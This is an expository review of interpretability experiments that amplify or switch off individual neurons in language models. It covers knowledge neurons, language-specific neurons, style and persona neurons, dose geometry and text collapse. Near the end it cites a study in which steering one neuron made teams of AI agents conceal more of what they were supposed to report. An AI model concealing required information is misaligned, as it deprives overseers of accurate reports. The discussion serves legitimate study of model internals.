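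Switching off the neurons also made the text less fluent, so Lai and colleagues added a decoding method that compares the predictions of different layers before choosing each word. Their final system depends on both steps.

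## Turning the same neurons up and down

Turning a neuron up is easier to compare with switching it off when one study does both to the same neurons. Between separate studies, the model, the neurons and the measure usually differ as well. Only a few studies have done both. To turn a neuron down, some set it to zero, while others push it as far below its usual value as they pushed it above.

### Neurons for facts

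One of the oldest tests also makes the most even comparison between turning neurons up and turning them down. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Given "The capital of Ireland is" and a blank, BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the researchers tracked the probability of "Dublin".

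They gave each neuron the score

score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(t·a) dt

where a is the neuron's usual value on the prompt, P(x) is the probability of the correct answer when a researcher holds the neuron at x, and P′ is how quickly that probability changes with x. In practice they raised the neuron from zero to its usual value in 20 steps and added up the effects. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one on most of a fact's prompts. That left about four neurons per fact, out of 36,864.

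Dai and colleagues then tested zeroing these neurons and, separately, doubling them for 27,738 facts with about nine prompts each. Zeroing made the correct answer 29.03 percent less probable on average, and doubling made it 31.17 percent more probable. For comparison, they did the same to a similar number of neurons chosen only because their values were high. Zeroing those lowered the probability by 1.47 percent, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27 percent.

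Zeroing and doubling a neuron move the residual stream equally far in opposite directions, and their effects are about equal in size. Percentages make rises look slightly bigger than falls, since a probability that drops by 29 percent has to rise by 41 percent to recover. Adjusting for this, zeroing had a slightly larger effect than doubling.

However, the zeroing result follows partly from how the neurons were chosen. The integral in the score equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost from zeroing that neuron alone, so Dai and colleagues picked neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The rise of 31 percent from doubling is more informative, because doubling takes the neurons outside the range used to select them, where their effect might have levelled off.

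They also tried to erase whole relations by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For places of birth, perplexity on the correct answers roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while on other relations it rose by only 1.1 percent. But BERT predicted birthplaces poorly even before the change, since a perplexity of 1,450 means that it typically gave the right one a probability of about 0.07 percent.

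#### Probabilities and answers

Later work has mostly challenged the idea that these neurons store knowledge. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same method to look for grammar in BERT. They found one neuron for plural words such as "these" and another for singular ones such as "this". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely. But it also made "scattered" less likely. That word can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting"), though it appears more often with plural ones. They conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", which reflect the words that tend to occur together.

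They also measured how often zeroing the neurons changed BERT's choice between a correct and an incorrect word, such as "those horses" and "that horses". At most 5.2 percent of its choices changed. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

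These results are compatible with those of Dai and colleagues. Suppose a model gives "Dublin" a probability of 60 percent and "Cork" 10 percent. A fall of 29 percent leaves "Dublin" at about 43 percent, still well ahead. Doubling the neurons' activations can't change a correct answer, since it only makes the leading word more likely. Someone reading only the model's answers, and not its probabilities, would usually see no difference in either case.

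### A neuron for naming capitals

Arora and colleagues found a neuron that often does change the model's answer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin.

They first estimated each neuron's influence on the answer by multiplying its value by a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the neuron's value changed slightly. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. They then multiplied the values in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. When they suppressed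 the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

Next, they scaled only the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. At each step they recorded the probabilities of the capital (Austin), the state (Texas) and the city in the question (Dallas). For most of the 50 questions, scaling this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

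That change presumably comes as the factor approaches 0, because the neuron normally favours capitals. If the model already answers "Austin", raising the factor to 2 can only make it more confident. So here the visible change comes from turning the neuron down, and any self-repair was too weak to prevent it.

Like the "John" neuron, this neuron has its effect when its activation is negative. Trying to turn it up by clamping it to a positive constant, instead of scaling it, would therefore have looked like turning it off.

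Arora and colleagues chose the neuron because it ranked highest in its group, so it doesn't represent neurons in general. The forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* describes a weaker neuron, in Google's Gemma-2-2B, tested on the same question about Dallas. Raising it by 0.25 to 2 increased the lead of "Austin" over "the" by 0.1 to 0.15 logits, which multiplies the odds by at most about 1.16. Setting it to zero or pushing it far in either direction sharply reduced the lead. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP output, so when one neuron's value becomes very large, the contributions of all the others in its layer shrink. This may partly explain why large pushes reduced the lead.

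Another experiment in the post moved a different neuron towards the value it has on a prompt about Sacramento. This raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from almost nothing to 15.4 percent. The comparison is loose because the neurons differ, but an upward push had a far larger effect when it promoted an answer the model wasn't already giving.

### Neurons for particular languages

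Many models write in dozens of languages, and some of their neurons are active mainly in one or a few of them. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for such neurons in six models and 18 languages. They first measured how often each neuron was active in each language and converted these frequencies to shares p₁ to p₁₈ that add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy

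H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₈ log p₁₈)

A neuron active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in all 18 has an entropy of log 18, about 2.89. Rahmanisa and colleagues kept roughly the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were rarely active.

To amplify a language, they clamped each of its neurons to the highest of that neuron's average values on individual sentences in the language. They clamped only the output of the activation function, which in these gated models is Swish(x_gate) or something similar. The other factor, x_in, still varied with the text.

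#### Shifting the language of an answer

The researchers tried turning the neurons both up and down in three small models. They gave each model an unfinished factual sentence in one language, such as "Dublin is the capital city of", and compared the probability of the correct ending in that language with the probability of the same ending in a target language. They then changed the target language's neurons and counted how often the balance moved towards the target, however slightly. A change unrelated to language should therefore score around 50 percent. A score near 0 is as clear a result as one near 100, because it means the balance almost always moved away from the target.

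The table shows the scores for sentences in Indonesian.

| Target language | Amplified | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99–100% | 84–100% |
| French | 100% | 60–86% |
| Italian | 100% | 83–89% |
| Russian | 100% | 3–19% |
| Thai | 100% | 1% |
| Tamil | 100% | 0% |
| Average of all 14 target languages | 96–99% | 44–45% |

(The ranges cover the three models. The averages printed in the paper are a few points lower because they divide the sum for 14 languages by 15.)

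Amplification worked for almost every language. The main exception was Malay, which is so close to Indonesian that the model may hardly distinguish them.

Zeroing had strong but opposite effects in different languages, so the average alone shows no clear effect. Zeroing the Russian, Thai or Tamil neurons nearly always moved the model away from that language, as expected, but zeroing the English, French or Italian neurons usually moved it towards that language.

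This may be because a nearly closed Swish gate outputs a slightly negative value. A French neuron's gate is probably nearly closed while the model reads Indonesian. The researchers set it to zero to switch it off, but this could have raised it slightly, for instance from −0.2 to 0. Rahmanisa and colleagues also set neurons to the 10th percentile of their values in the sentence, which is probably a little below zero. The average score then fell to between 10 and 19 percent, so this setting moved the model away from most target languages.

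#### The cost to other languages

Rahmanisa and colleagues also measured how amplification affected accuracy. On XWinograd, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun or a missing phrase refers to, amplifying a language's neurons in the Southeast Asian model SeaLLMs-v3-7B raised accuracy in that language by 1.27 points on average and lowered it in the other languages by 6.71 points. Across all six models and three tests, the average change ranged from −0.76 to +1.27 points in the neurons' own language and from −7.19 to +0.54 points in other languages.

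Clamping the neurons changes them only a little on text in their own language, because it sets them to a value they already often take there. On text in another language, where they are mostly inactive, the same clamp changes them much more. The two figures therefore reflect interventions of different sizes, and the small gain in the neurons' own language doesn't show that amplification is weak.

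Earlier studies of language-specific neurons mostly set them to zero, and Rahmanisa and colleagues cite these studies as evidence that the neurons matter for a model's abilities in the corresponding language. If so, a model reading French already gets most of the benefit it can get from its French neurons, so removing them could hurt its French more than amplifying them helps.

In translation, the effect of amplifying neurons depends heavily on what the model would have done anyway. The researchers asked SeaLLMs-v3-7B to translate English into French, either naming the language or asking only for "the target language". They compared its BLEU scores with and without the French neurons amplified.

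| Instruction | Without intervention | French neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Names French | 30.47 | 29.11 |
| Doesn't name a language | 0.32 | 25.01 |

When the prompt didn't name a language, amplifying the neurons supplied the missing information and brought the model most of the way to a normal translation. When the prompt did name the language, amplification made the translation slightly worse.

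### Neurons that respond to literary prose

In the language experiments, each direction at least had a consistent effect within a language. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports the odder result that removing neurons for literary style and amplifying them both made a model's writing more literary.

Enkhbayar ran GPT-2 Medium on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on an imitation of it by GPT-4. For each of the 32,768 MLP neurons in the last eight layers, he divided the difference between its average values on the two texts by the typical spread. This gives Cohen's d, a standard measure of how well two groups separate. The highest-ranked neurons responded to short words such as "took" and "put", or to the boundaries between clauses.

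He then zeroed different numbers of the best-separating neurons in layer 21 while the model continued passages from the story. A style score, which combined short words, long sentences and frequent commas, changed as follows.

| Neurons zeroed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in style score | −13.4% | about 0 | −8.0% | +10.8% | +14.0% | +25.7% |

He amplified 20 neurons in each layer by multiplying their values by 2.5. The share of short words rose from 38.2 to 46.1 percent, the average sentence grew from 18.4 to 21.8 words, and comma density rose by more than a third. The style score combines these same three measures, so amplification would almost certainly have raised it too.

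Enkhbayar suggests that neurons which respond to literary text may make the model less likely to write it. That could be true of some neurons, just as a neuron that detects birds needn't make the model write about them. But how he chose the neurons offers a simpler explanation. He amplified only neurons with higher values on Melville than on GPT-4's prose, but he chose neurons to remove by the size of the difference, regardless of which text had the higher value. If many of the 50 neurons he zeroed responded more to GPT-4's prose, removing them should have a similar effect to amplifying the neurons that responded more to Melville.

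The results are also noisy. Each amplification setting produced three passages of 250 tokens, perhaps 30 sentences altogether, and in the removal test the score fell, rose, fell and rose again as more neurons were removed. Zeroing 50 random neurons would have shown how much the score varies by chance. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since the largest value of d is 1.4 in the abstract but 3.12 in a table.

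The style score is doubtful because a rambling sentence full of short words and commas would do well on it. The sample from the unaltered model follows Melville's real opening almost word for word, including his "somewhat singular set of men". The amplified version changes this phrase to "a queer set of men". A text can therefore score as more like Melville even when it has moved away from his own sentence.

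### A character who is already friendly

After the four Neuronary recipes had failed, Chawla and Dhiman found a neuron for their texting character. They pushed it equally hard in both directions, scored both directions on the same scale and included random neurons.

They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. To "Can we meet again soon?", for example, one reply began "Maybe next week" and the other "Yes, please!" They fed both versions through Qwen3.5-4B and scored every neuron by

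score = (‖v‖ / ‖r‖) · (average value on guarded replies − average value on eager replies)

Because of the first factor, a neuron ranks highly only if its usual variation between the two styles would noticeably change the residual stream. An earlier search had compared guarded replies with a typical assistant's, and the neurons it found either had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. The new search led to neuron 7515 in layer 9.

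Three language models from different companies rated the replies without information about how the researchers had produced them. They scored distance from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back).

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single messages** | | | |
| No push | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons, dose +0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose +0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
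| Neuron 7515, dose +0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |
| **Conversations** | | | |
| No push | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.52 |
| Neuron 7515, dose +0.3 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.05 |
| Neuron 7515, dose −0.3 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.39 |

In conversations, pushing the neuron up raised rater A's distance score by 1.82 points, and pushing it down lowered the score by 0.01. This difference doesn't show that the neuron works in only one direction, because the character was friendly to begin with. Its score started at 1.56, so it could rise by 3.44 points but fall by only 0.56.

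Turning the neurons up moved the ratings 53 percent of the way to the top of the scale for raters A and B, and 44 percent for rater C. Turning them down moved the ratings 2, 31 and 25 percent of the way to the bottom for raters A, B and C respectively. Lack of room on the scale therefore explains much of the difference between the two effects, but perhaps not all of it.

The order of the messages complicates the comparison. In these conversations, the push changed direction between messages on a schedule, so a warm reply often followed a cold one by the same character. Without any push, the character might have stayed cold for a while. The push toward warmth could therefore have had a real effect by returning the character immediately to its usual friendliness, even if the averages don't show it. Leaving some replies after a cold one unpushed would have tested this.

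The scale may also miss some of the warmth, because a fully engaged reply and a gushing one both score 1 for distance. In an early trial at twice the dose, pushing the neuron down made the character effusive.

Chawla and Dhiman pushed the neuron down by as much as they pushed it up but never set it to zero, so their study can't show whether the character would still be distant without it.

#### Comparison with random neurons

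The random neurons also made the character more distant, by up to 0.88 points. A push of this size seems to disturb the reply almost regardless of which neuron receives it, and because the reply starts out enthusiastic, most disturbances will make it score as more distant. Neuron 7515 had a clearly larger effect than any of the three random neurons, but three is a small sample from a layer of 9,216. If one neuron in five could match 7515's effect, three chosen at random would all have smaller effects about half the time.

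For comparison, one random neuron was pushed on the same schedule in the conversations. Out of 24 planned changes of mood, the raters judged that the character followed 21, 19 and 18 with neuron 7515 and went the wrong way in 1 or 2. With the random neuron, it followed 7 to 9 and went the wrong way in 7 to 12. These counts are better evidence than the averages, because a push that only made the replies worse wouldn't make them alternate between warm and cold on schedule.

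All these numbers come from small samples. The single-message scores average 27 replies, from nine prompts with three random seeds each, and the conversation scores come from three six-turn dialogues, also with three seeds. Chawla and Dhiman chose the neuron and the doses by trial and error in earlier rounds, but used new prompts for the final round. A person who compared replies without knowing their source also tended to find neuron 7515's replies more distant than the controls, but judged many pairs about the same.

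The neuron's effect depends on the character prompt. On ordinary assistant tasks with no character prompt, pushing neuron 7515 up by 0.3 lowered warmth only from 3.28 to 3.06 and left the quality of the work almost unchanged. When the model was playing a character, the same push affected even its answers to arithmetic questions. Without the push, the character answered 9 times 6 correctly three times out of three. With it, the character did so once, and other replies included "Who cares about math". Every number it gave was right, so the push seems to have made the character less willing to answer without making it worse at multiplication.

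### The results side by side

The five studies differ on whether turning neurons up or down has the clearer effect. Dai and colleagues pushed equally hard in both directions and got about equal effects. In the other studies, the clearer effect usually came from moving the model away from what it was already doing, which was naming a capital, writing Indonesian or being friendly. Enkhbayar's results don't fit this pattern, but they are too noisy to be strong evidence against it.

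| Study | Neurons | Turned down | Turned up | Clearer direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | About 4 per fact in BERT | Zeroed: correct answer 29% less probable | Doubled: correct answer 31% more probable | Neither |
| Arora and colleagues | 1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Scaled towards 0: top answer probably changes from capital to state in most questions | Scaled up to 2: little room for the answer to change | Probably down |
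| Rahmanisa and colleagues | About 1% of neurons, in three small models | Zeroed: away from some target languages, towards others | Clamped high: towards nearly every target language | Up |
| Enkhbayar | 50 zeroed or 160 amplified in GPT-2 Medium | Style score 26% higher | More short words and commas, longer sentences | Unclear |
| Chawla and Dhiman | 1 in Qwen3.5-4B | Dose −0.3: distance 1.55, against 1.56 with no push | Dose +0.3: distance 3.38 | Up |

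## How far one neuron can push a model before the text breaks down

Doses in these experiments vary widely, from Chawla and Dhiman's 0.3 to the 1.25 that the *Neuron Persona Library* tries first. To interpret a dose, Liu converts it into the angle by which it turns the residual stream. Liu then measures how far the stream has to turn before the model behaves differently and how far it can turn before the text collapses.

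### From dose to angle

When a researcher adds a multiple of a neuron's output vector to the residual stream, the two vectors form the shorter sides of a very nearly right-angled triangle, and the resulting stream is the longest side.

Take the original stream's length as 1. The push then has length g, the dose, and by Pythagoras' theorem the new stream has length √(1 + g²). The stream has turned by arctan g, the angle whose tangent is g. Its alignment with the output vector, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, is

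alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

An alignment of 0 means the stream is at a right angle to the output vector, and 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. Later layers normalize the stream, so Liu measures only the change in its direction and ignores the added length.

| Dose | Turn | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 |
| 1.25 | 51° | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 68° | 0.93 |

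Doubling the dose from 1.25 to 2.5 turns the stream only 17 degrees further, because it already points mostly along the output vector.

Liu measured the alignment for eight neurons in each of six models, and the results closely matched the formula at every dose. The rest of the formula is geometry, so the match mainly confirms that the right angle is a fair assumption.

A few neurons are exceptions because the stream is already aligned with their output vectors before the push. If that initial alignment is s, a dose of g changes it to (s + g) / √(1 + 2sg + g²). With s = 0.2, a dose of 0.3 along the output vector gives an alignment of 0.45, but the same dose in the opposite direction gives only −0.10. Equal doses in the two directions are therefore not an even test of such a neuron.

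### Where behaviour changes and where text collapses

Liu's clearest example is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Given "3+4=", the model normally adds, but with a strong enough push on this neuron, the model writes "3 × 4 = 12". A program can check whether the answer is the sum or the product, so the experiment needs no human or AI judge.

The model adds until the alignment reaches about 0.3, then multiplies. The output begins to break down at about 0.75 and, according to Liu, collapses fully near 0.84. Liu calls the lower threshold the trigger and the upper one the ceiling. A neuron can control a behaviour only if its trigger is below its ceiling, since otherwise the text breaks down before the alignment reaches the trigger.

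Neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B has a similar range, with a trigger of 0.32 and a ceiling of 0.84. When Liu pushed it and asked in English what a computer is, the model answered in Chinese. Both neurons work only when pushed in the direction opposite to their output vectors.

Alignments from 0.3 to 0.84 correspond to doses from about 0.31 to 1.55. Other behaviours need a larger dose. One neuron in Qwen3.5-2B makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible", but only once the alignment reaches about 0.6, which is a dose of 0.75.

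#### Comparison with random neurons

For each of these two neurons, Liu also pushed ten random neurons from the same layer at matching strengths. None of them changed the language or the operator. The model kept writing fluent English and correct sums, so the pushes hadn't broken it. Because the sample is small, Liu estimates that up to 28 percent of the layer's neurons could still have the effect.

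The two neurons also overrode the prompt. The model switched to Chinese even when told to answer only in English, and multiplied even after worked examples of addition. Another seven randomly chosen neurons for each task never caused a switch under any of these prompts.

#### How long the model writes

The measured trigger point depends partly on how much text the researcher lets the model write. Qwen3-4B switched to Chinese at the first token when the alignment was 0.28, took 96 tokens to switch at 0.20, and didn't switch at all below about 0.18. A test that stopped after 20 tokens would have missed the switch at 0.20 and put the trigger point higher.

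The product never appeared within the first six tokens at any strength Liu tried, partly because the answer comes last in "3 × 4 = 12".

When Liu stopped pushing partway through, the model usually went back to addition but stayed in Chinese. The Chinese text already written seems to be the cause, since the model also continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when it was given a Chinese opening and no push.

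#### Behaviours without a controlling neuron

Liu found no single neuron that makes Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON, a structured data format. A scan of 1,200 neurons found none. A quicker test of 57,344 neurons found many that made an opening brace more likely, but none of the best candidates made the model write valid JSON for most prompts.

A search for a neuron that reverses sorting order also failed. Pushing some neurons made the model sort two of twelve lists from largest to smallest, although the prompt asked for smallest to largest. Those were the only two lists that began with their largest number, and many unrelated neurons had the same effect, so the model was probably just continuing from the first number. Testing only those two lists would have made each of these neurons appear to control sorting order.

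Results also vary between models. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, 2026) switched English to Chinese on 99.1 percent of 580 prompts by adding a direction to the residual stream, but this worked in only 3 of the 19 models tested.

### Why a strong push ruins the text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as a push gets stronger, the probabilities of the next word come to depend only on the push's direction. Every layer after the push adds its own vector to the stream, but it computes that vector from a normalized input, which limits the vector's size. A large enough push therefore outweighs everything else. The prompt and the words the model has just written no longer affect what comes next, so the model tends to repeat the same few words.

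The proof covers any direction added at every token, including a neuron's output vector. It describes a limit, though, and doesn't give the strength at which real text breaks down.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied the approach to that limit in a simplified model, where each word's logit changes at a constant rate as the push gets stronger. Suppose a push towards joy leaves the logit of "the" unchanged but, per unit of strength, raises that of "happy" by 2 and that of "ecstatic" by 3. If these were the only three words, their probabilities might change like this.

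| Strength | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% |

As steering strength increases, the word "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, because "ecstatic" overtakes it. At a strength of 2, the model can still produce a range of joyful words, but at 4 it almost always produces the same one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this rise and fall in tests on eleven language models. In some cases, a punctuation mark became the most likely token, which also ruined the text.

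Even a weak push does some harm. On ordinary text, loss at first rises with the square of the strength, so halving a small push cuts the added loss to about a quarter. At very high strengths the loss levels off because the model's output no longer depends on its input.

### Collapse in different models

To find where text breaks down in practice, Liu took 24 random neurons in each of several models and pushed each one harder and harder until the output collapsed. Liu divided the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words by the total number of pairs, and counted any score below 0.30 as collapse. A reply of "bird" repeated ten times has nine pairs but only one distinct pair, so it scores 0.11.

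| Model | Average dose at collapse | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Four Qwen models | 1.37–1.65 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 |

In every model except Gemma, simple switches begin at a strength of about 0.3, and a researcher can push four or five times harder than that before the text collapses. In Gemma, the text collapses at about 0.3.

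Individual neurons vary around these averages. In Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation is about a third of the average. If the collapse doses follow a normal distribution, about 39 percent of that model's neurons would collapse at a dose of 1.25 or lower. This fits the large number of retries in the *Neuron Persona Library*'s survey of the related Qwen3-8B.

#### Why Gemma is fragile

Liu's explanation is that one entry accounts for nearly all the length of Gemma's residual stream. Suppose a stream has length 100 and its largest entry is 97. The other entries then have a combined length of about 24. A dose of 0.31 adds a vector of length 31, which is small compared with the whole stream but larger than the other entries combined. If those entries hold most of the information about the text, the added vector overwhelms it.

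This fits Gemma but explains little about the other models. A few entries also dominate Phi-3.5-mini's stream, yet it tolerates a dose of 1.38. Across eight models, the link between concentration and fragility wasn't statistically significant.

Dose is also harder to define in Gemma. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) found that the length of the stream varies much more from text to text in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama and Qwen models. Dividing the push by a typical length is therefore less accurate, and the same push may affect one text mildly and ruin another.

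#### Clamping and adding in Gemma

Gemma's rescaling of the MLP output, mentioned earlier, limits how far clamping can turn the stream.

Suppose the other neurons in a layer together produce a vector of length 10. If a researcher clamps one neuron so that it contributes a vector of length 30, the combined output points mostly along that neuron's output vector. Raising the contribution to 300 makes it point there almost exactly, but rescaling brings the output back to about the same length, so the increase has little further effect.

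Liu clamped four neurons in Gemma-3-4B to values as high as 80 and as low as −80. The residual stream's alignment with a neuron's output vector never rose above 0.19, which means that the whole MLP could contribute only about a fifth of the stream's length. The text stayed coherent, but the stream didn't turn far enough to change the model's behaviour. Adding the output vector directly to the stream can raise the alignment to 0.9, but the text breaks down at about 0.3.

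A neuron in a Gemma model can still have an effect. The "Sacramento" experiment described earlier considerably raised the probability of one word in Gemma-2-2B. Changing the odds of a word can take a much weaker intervention than switching the language of a whole reply.

### Length still matters

Liu treats alignment as the only thing that matters. To test a similar idea, Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as sentiment and toxicity from the residual stream in seven models. The classifiers did about as well with only the stream's direction as with the full stream, but little better than chance with only its length. So the direction seems to hold the information about these properties.

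But the stream's length affected fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva turned the stream until its alignment with a concept direction was 0.7, then varied its length without changing its direction. Making the stream 20 percent longer than it was originally reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the effect on the intended behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

Part of the reason may be that normalization removes the length from each layer's input but not from the residual stream itself. Later layers add their vectors to the full stream, and a vector of a given size changes the direction of a short stream more than that of a long one. Another reason, Aparin and Gaintseva suggest, is that a large change in direction at a fixed length leaves less room for other information.

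Adding a vector lengthens the residual stream, by about 40 percent at an alignment of 0.7. Liu's ceilings come from adding vectors, so they may be too high for methods that rotate the stream while keeping its length fixed.

### Testing the predictions

As Liu acknowledges, the rule that the trigger must be below the ceiling is close to a definition, since control means changing the behaviour before the text collapses. The theory is useful only if someone can predict both thresholds before pushing the neuron.

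Liu tried this on fifteen neurons that hadn't contributed to the theory. Liu predicted the ceilings from the model's weights and one run on generic text, and the triggers from the type of behaviour. Liu also recorded in advance whether each neuron would be able to control its behaviour, and was right about eleven of them. Always guessing "yes" would have been right for ten.

Two of the wrong verdicts were about neurons near the end of the model. Pushing them did not change the behaviour at any strength that left the text coherent, probably because too few layers came after them to act on the push.

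Liu considers the size of the errors in the predicted ceilings a better test. The average error was 0.14 on the alignment scale. But going by Liu's figures for the individual neurons, the much simpler rule of guessing 0.83 for every Qwen or Llama neuron and 0.30 for every Gemma neuron gives the same average error. The theory's additional adjustments for particular models and layers therefore didn't improve these predictions. Its valuable part is the unit of measurement, because when a push is expressed relative to the length of the stream, the text collapses at roughly similar strengths for most neurons in a model family.

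The trigger is harder to predict. Liu looked for signs of control in the effects of pushes below the trigger, but these didn't distinguish controlling neurons from random ones in the same layers. For now, the only way to find a neuron's trigger is to keep pushing harder and check the output.

### Neurons that gradient scores miss

Testing every neuron at several strengths takes a lot of computation, so researchers often rank neurons first by a gradient score, which here measures how much a very slight push changes a chosen word's lead over the alternatives. Liu's two switches ranked low on this score. The language neuron was in the bottom few percent, although pushing it changed the language on all 12 test prompts. The operator neuron came last in a group of 61.

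One problem is that the score increases with the length of the output vector. If two neurons have output vectors that point in the same direction but one vector is twice as long, the neuron with the longer vector gets twice the score and reaches the collapse dose at half the value. The ranking therefore favours neurons that ruin the text at lower values.

The more important problem is that the effect of a tiny push can poorly predict the effect of a large one. Suppose the model prefers English to Chinese by 3 logits. Pushing neuron A reduces this lead by 5 logits per unit of alignment, and pushing neuron B reduces it by 40 times the square of the alignment.

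| Alignment | English lead with A pushed | English lead with B pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.95 | 2.996 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

A has the higher gradient score because B's effect is zero at the start. But at an alignment of 0.3, only B has changed the language.

Liu suggests that the real switches work somewhat like B. A small push along their output vectors hardly affects the next word directly, and the behaviour changes only when later layers respond to a larger push. But curves of this kind didn't reliably predict the triggers or help with the search. When Liu ranked 200 neurons by how sharply the effect curved, the top ones didn't change the operator. The search worked when Liu compared neurons' values on contrasting prompts, chose those that differed most, and then pushed them.

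Two neurons are too few to show that gradient scores usually fail, and Liu limits the claim to scores based on small pushes and the next token. Arora and colleagues used gradients to find their neuron for naming capitals, and scaling it changed the model's answers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) is also evidence against a general failure. In that study, a steering vector raised the probability of a chosen word when the vector's direction favoured that word in the model's final layer, and had no effect when it didn't.

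The difference may lie in what each study tried to change. A vector that directly promotes "Austin" is a good way to get that answer, and a gradient score will detect it. Switching to Chinese changes every word of the reply, so no single word's logit represents the change well.

### One direction, four behaviours

So far, a stronger push has meant more of the same behaviour until the text collapses. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that a stronger push can instead bring out a different behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector with four strengths, each of which steers a model towards only one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment.

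The linear representation hypothesis holds that a direction in the residual stream represents a concept, and that moving further along it means more of that concept. Hewitt's vector contradicts the second part, because the model does something different at each strength even though the direction stays the same. A researcher who tried only one strength would label the vector with one behaviour and miss the other three.

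A label based on a strong push may not describe the neuron's usual effect. For example, a neuron that makes the model write about a ghost at a dose of 1.25 has turned the stream by 51 degrees, much further than most neurons turn it on ordinary text. Its effect at everyday values could be unrelated to ghosts. To find out, a researcher would have to try several doses, including small ones, and label each result separately.

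It is unclear how often real neurons behave like Hewitt's vector, which was trained to have four meanings at four strengths. Hewitt answers the possible objection that such a vector is artificial by saying that steering vectors made by averaging a model's internal states are no more natural, and asks critics to define "natural." That is a fair answer for steering vectors, but a neuron's output vector comes from the model's own training, which was not designed to give it several meanings.

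Shone and Dunlap found that real neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, but they sampled what neurons contribute when the model processes text normally. A neuron with one clear meaning in normal processing could still produce something unrelated when a researcher pushes it twenty times harder.

In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Methods that raise dozens or thousands of neurons together also add up their output vectors, so the combination could do something that none of the neurons' labels would suggest, even if a researcher had tested each neuron separately and labelled it correctly.

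## Why amplifying often looks clearer than switching off

When researchers amplify a neuron, a new topic, language or attitude often appears in the text. When they switch the same neuron off, they often notice no change. *Nothing to Declare* (2026) reports that steering a single neuron made teams of AI agents conceal more of what they were supposed to report in four of five tasks, but removing that neuron's contribution had negligible effects.

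Amplifying the neuron and ablating it can give such different results for at least six reasons, most of which have little to do with how the model normally uses the neuron. The difference alone therefore doesn't show that the neuron controls concealment or that ablation is a poor test.

### Ablation is usually a very small push

A researcher can amplify a neuron as far as they like, but ablating it removes only what it was adding. Suppose a neuron adds a vector that is at right angles to the residual stream and 1 percent as long. Removing this vector turns the stream by about 0.6 degrees. Amplifying the neuron at a dose of 1.25, the *Neuron Persona Library*'s starting point, turns the stream by 51 degrees. The second change is 125 times as long as the first, so the two are unlikely to have equally visible effects.

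The real neuron in *Nothing to Declare* shows a similar gap. A dose of −0.25 had the same effect on its output as lowering its value by 6.38, which is 64 times the standard deviation of its values while the model was writing. If the study measured dose as a fraction of the stream's length, one standard deviation corresponds to a dose of about 0.004. The neuron's normal variation would then turn the stream by about 0.2 degrees, while the researchers' dose would turn it by 14.

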